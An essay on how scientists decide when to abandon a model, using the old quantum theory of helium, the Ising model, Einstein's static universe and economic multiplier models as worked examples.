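In 1916 Sommerfeld's relativistic version of Bohr's atomic model explained the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, a tiny splitting of its lines. In 1928 physicists derived the energy levels from Paul Dirac's quantum-mechanical equation for the electron and got exactly Sommerfeld's formula. *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) calls this the "Sommerfeld Puzzle", since Sommerfeld's electron had a definite orbit and no spin. *Rise and premature fall of the old quantum theory* (Bucher, 2008) attributes the match to two errors that cancel. The formula's close fit to the measured spectrum was therefore poor evidence that the electron follows an orbit.

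The orbit model worked poorly for helium, which has two electrons. *Blurred orbits and blurred particles* (Gimeno and Xipell, 2025) describes five arrangements of orbits that physicists tried. Bohr's put both electrons on one circle and implied that removing the first takes 28.8 electronvolts. The measured value at the time was 25.4 ± 0.25, and the modern one is 24.6. In 1922 John Van Vleck finished a laborious calculation for two crossed orbits and got 20.7, which is about as far below the modern value as Bohr's result was above it.

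Until 1923, someone could still have hoped that a better calculation would rescue the old quantum theory, as Clairaut's had rescued Newton's theory of gravity. Max Born and Werner Heisenberg made that less likely by analysing a whole family of possible electron orbits in helium instead of a single arrangement. None of the orbits the theory allowed fitted the measured spectrum. Born and Heisenberg concluded that either the quantum rules were wrong or the electrons did not obey ordinary mechanics. The theory also failed for the ion in which two protons share one electron. Wolfgang Pauli's calculation implied that this ion would fall apart, but experiments showed that it is stable.

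Even so, physicists could not tell from the residuals exactly when to abandon the theory. According to *Kuhn Losses Regained* (2012), Van Vleck continued to think that the theory was essentially right and only the details of the orbits were wrong. Bucher still defends the orbits, arguing that physicists wrongly excluded paths on which the electron passes straight through the nucleus, and that including them gives good energies for helium and the ion. Nobody can prove that every repair will fail. But Bucher concedes that the old theory also lacked spin, the wave nature of particles and the statistics of identical particles, and quantum mechanics supplied all of these while solving the same problems.

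### How the Ising model gained acceptance

Wilhelm Lenz proposed the Ising model in 1920, and his student Ernst Ising solved it for a single line of spins. He found that the line does not become magnetic at any temperature above zero. Heat can break the order by creating just one pair of unlike neighbours, beyond which every spin points the other way. This takes the same energy however long the line is, and a long line has many places where it can happen. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022) reports that Ising thought the model would fail in higher dimensions too.

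He was wrong about that. In two dimensions, the energy of the boundary around a reversed patch grows with the boundary's length, so order can survive at low temperatures. As with the Moon, the error came from too limited a calculation. But physicists still had reason to doubt the model. Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional version in 1944, and many regarded his result as a mathematical curiosity. Luo and Chua repeat a joke of the time that people who worked on the model had caught "the Ising disease".

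Opinion changed in the 1960s, when experimenters measured critical exponents more carefully. One of these, δ, relates a fluid's pressure to its density at the critical temperature. The pressure's difference from its critical value is proportional to the density's difference from its critical value, raised to the power δ.

| Source of the value | δ |
| --- | --- |
| Van der Waals equation and other mean-field theories | 3 |
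| Ising model in three dimensions, 1964 estimate | 5.20 ± 0.15 |
| Measurements available in 1964 | about 4.2 |
| Ising model in three dimensions, modern calculation | 4.79 |
| Fluids, from modern measurements of related exponents | about 4.8 |

The 1964 figures were weak evidence for the Ising model. Its estimate was too high by 1.0, only slightly closer than the older theories, which were too low by 1.2, and the measured value lay far outside the estimate's stated uncertainty. Stronger evidence came later, when better calculations lowered the Ising value and better measurements raised the observed value until they met near 4.8, while the mean-field value stayed at 3.

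This history doesn't quite fit Luo and Chua's description of a model that improves through refinement. Physicists kept the same grid and forces between neighbours, but they improved the calculations and measurements and changed what they used the model for. A review of experiments from 1961 to 1965 still found the model inadequate for real ferromagnets, the materials it was meant to describe, but by then it was succeeding with fluids. A persistent mismatch between a model and its target may therefore be a reason to try the model on something else before discarding it.

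### A universe that cannot stay still

Sometimes a theorist can find a serious fault in a model without any new measurements, by changing an assumption slightly. Luo and Chua's example of a failed idealisation, Einstein's static universe of 1917, had such a fault. Einstein assumed that matter is spread evenly and is, on average, at rest. His equations did not allow this, so he added a term with a constant λ, which in modern terms acts as a repulsion that balances gravity. The balance requires

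λ = 4πGρ/c²,

where ρ is the average density of matter.

Suppose this universe becomes larger by a small fraction x. Its density falls by about 3x, so gravity weakens while the repulsion stays the same, and the universe expands faster:

d²x/dt² = 4πGρx.

A slight contraction grows in the same way. Once under way, the change increases by a factor of about 2.7 in every interval of 1/√(4πGρ), the time light takes to travel the radius of this universe.

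In letters from 1917, Einstein put the density of the universe at about 10⁻²² grams per cubic centimetre. The interval is then about 3.5 million years, and an imbalance of one part in a million would become large in roughly 50 million years, much less than the age of the oldest rocks geologists had dated. But in 1926 Edwin Hubble estimated a density of 1.5 × 10⁻³¹, which makes the interval about 90 billion years. The instability alone therefore did not rule out a universe that had been nearly static since the Earth formed, though it did mean that no real universe, with its uneven matter, could stay static for ever.

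In 1930 Arthur Eddington published a proof that Einstein's static model of the universe was unstable. *Einstein's aborted attempt at a dynamic steady-state universe* (2014) recounts that Einstein stayed with him in Cambridge that June. When Einstein abandoned the model in 1931, he said its instability was reason enough, but he also cited Hubble's evidence that distant galaxies are moving away. *Einstein's 1917 Static Model of the Universe* (2017) finds it surprising that he had not checked the model's stability in 1917.

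Einstein discarded the cosmological constant, λ, along with his static model of the universe, since he had introduced it only to keep matter at rest. The model's instability counted against the exact balance it required between λ and the density of matter, but gave no reason to think that λ was zero. At the end of the twentieth century, astronomers found evidence that λ is not zero.

Under Earman's principle, a modeller has to give up only the results that disappear when the assumption changes. In Einstein's case, the result that disappeared was the one he had built the model to obtain.

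### Assumptions that change their meaning

In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions. He was answering critics who had found that firms do not try to maximise their expected returns. He reasoned that economists may assume that firms maximise profit, just as physicists may assume a vacuum.

Mäki thinks Friedman's comparison between assuming that firms pursue profit and assuming that a body falls in a vacuum is confused. Assuming a vacuum removes an outside influence on the body, so the matching assumption in economics is that firms have no motive other than profit. The pursuit of profit is more like gravity, the cause under study, and physicists care whether gravity exists. Mäki also doubts that Friedman thought only predictions matter, since Friedman writes in the same essay that a theory includes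 a claim about which forces are important.

Taken literally, Friedman's rule works for conditions in which someone has already tested the predictions. Physicists who followed it would have rightly kept using Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen. But the rule helps little with new conditions. A physicist who knows that v = gt assumes a vacuum can tell without a test that it won't work for a parachute, but one who knows only that it has predicted short falls well can't.

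In 1981 the philosopher Alan Musgrave distinguished three claims a theorist may be making by ignoring a factor: that the factor is negligible, that the theory applies only where it is absent, or that ignoring it is a first step. Mäki builds on these claims in his list of what an economist may mean by assuming away foreign trade.

A textbook model of government spending shows what can go wrong when economists confuse these claims. Suppose people save a share s of each extra dollar they earn and spend a share m on imports. The rest becomes someone else's income, and the same thing happens again. An extra dollar of government spending therefore raises total income by

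1/(s + m)

dollars. If s is 0.2 and there is no trade, this comes to 5 dollars. If m is 0.3, it is only 2.

An economist assumes that trade is negligible and uses the multiplier model without trade to advise a country where m, the share of each extra dollar of income spent on imports, is 0.3. The model predicts that income will rise by 5 dollars for each dollar spent, but it rises by 2. She defends the model by saying it was meant only for countries without trade. When told that hardly any exist, she calls it a first step, but she uses it to advise the same country again the next year.

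Each of her replies could be reasonable if she kept to it. If she claims that trade is negligible, she has to say for what purpose. For example, keeping the error within 10% requires m to be no more than 0.02. If the model applies only to some countries, she has to say which ones before she sees the results. If it is a first step, she has to take the next one, which here only means adding m. She avoids all three obligations by changing her claim after each failure, so no result can count against the model.

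### When a rival is better in every way

A less accurate model may still be worth keeping if it takes fewer resources to use, is clearer or is more general than its rivals. If a rival is more accurate and the model has none of these advantages over it, the model is dominated, and there is no good reason to use it except perhaps to avoid the trouble of switching.

Van Vleck's crossed orbits are a good example. The energy needed to remove both of helium's electrons is 79.0 electronvolts. His result implies about 75.1, which is 5% too low, and took a great deal of work. A short quantum-mechanical calculation, in which each electron partly shields the other from the nucleus, gives

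2 × (2 − 5/16)² × 13.6 = 77.5 electronvolts,

which is 2% too low. The same method also works for other atoms.

Bohr's single circle is a less clear case. Its formula has 1/4 in place of 5/16, which gives 83.3 electronvolts, 5% too high. The derivation needs only school algebra, so someone who wanted a rough figure for the total could still use it. But for the energy needed to remove just the first electron, the same error in electronvolts is 17%. For hydrogen's energy levels, Bohr's formula is accurate to about 2 parts in 100,000 and is still the quickest way to calculate them.

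Whether one model dominates another therefore depends on the purpose and the range of conditions. It can also change over time. If people keep a model only because it is easy to calculate with, it loses that advantage once computers make its rival just as easy. A model with no rival can't fail the test, however bad it is, but a simple baseline, such as a constant forecast, can serve as the rival.

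### What people give up when they discard a model

Einstein stopped believing in his static universe in 1931, but others went on using it. Eddington preferred a universe that started in Einstein's static state and then expanded, and some cosmologists have recently revived this idea as the "emergent universe". They need the static state to last a long time and then end, so some instability is useful to them. A model that doesn't describe the present universe can still be a candidate for how it began.

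Discarding a research programme means no longer trying to improve the model. Most physicists stopped developing Bohr's orbits after 1925, when they had a better theory to work on. They still use the old formulas as a first approximation, and the classical orbits that Bokulich discusses are useful for interpreting hydrogen's spectrum in a magnetic field. The Ising model is an example of the risk of stopping too early. Few physicists took it seriously for decades, but the few who kept working on it hardly burdened the others and produced the calculations the others later needed.

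Physicists may also stop using a model for calculations in one range and keep it in another. The van der Waals equation predicts density poorly very close to the critical point. If the pressure of a fluid at its critical temperature comes 1,000 times closer to the critical pressure, the equation implies that the density comes 10 times closer to its critical value. In real fluids, where the critical exponent δ is about 4.8, the density comes only about 4 times closer. Away from the critical point, the equation is still a convenient correction to the ideal gas law.

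A model can remain useful for teaching after all of these other uses have ended. *Spreading the gospel* (2011) notes that elementary textbooks still present Bohr's planetary atom, although physicists abandoned the theory in 1925. Bucher values the model because students can picture it, which is hard with quantum mechanics. But they also learn from it that a hydrogen atom is flat and that its electron always has orbital angular momentum. In the lowest state, the atom is actually spherical and its orbital angular momentum is zero. A teacher can correct both errors in the lesson that introduces the model. If students still come away believing that atoms are tiny solar systems, that is a good reason to drop the model from the course, even though it gives the right energies.
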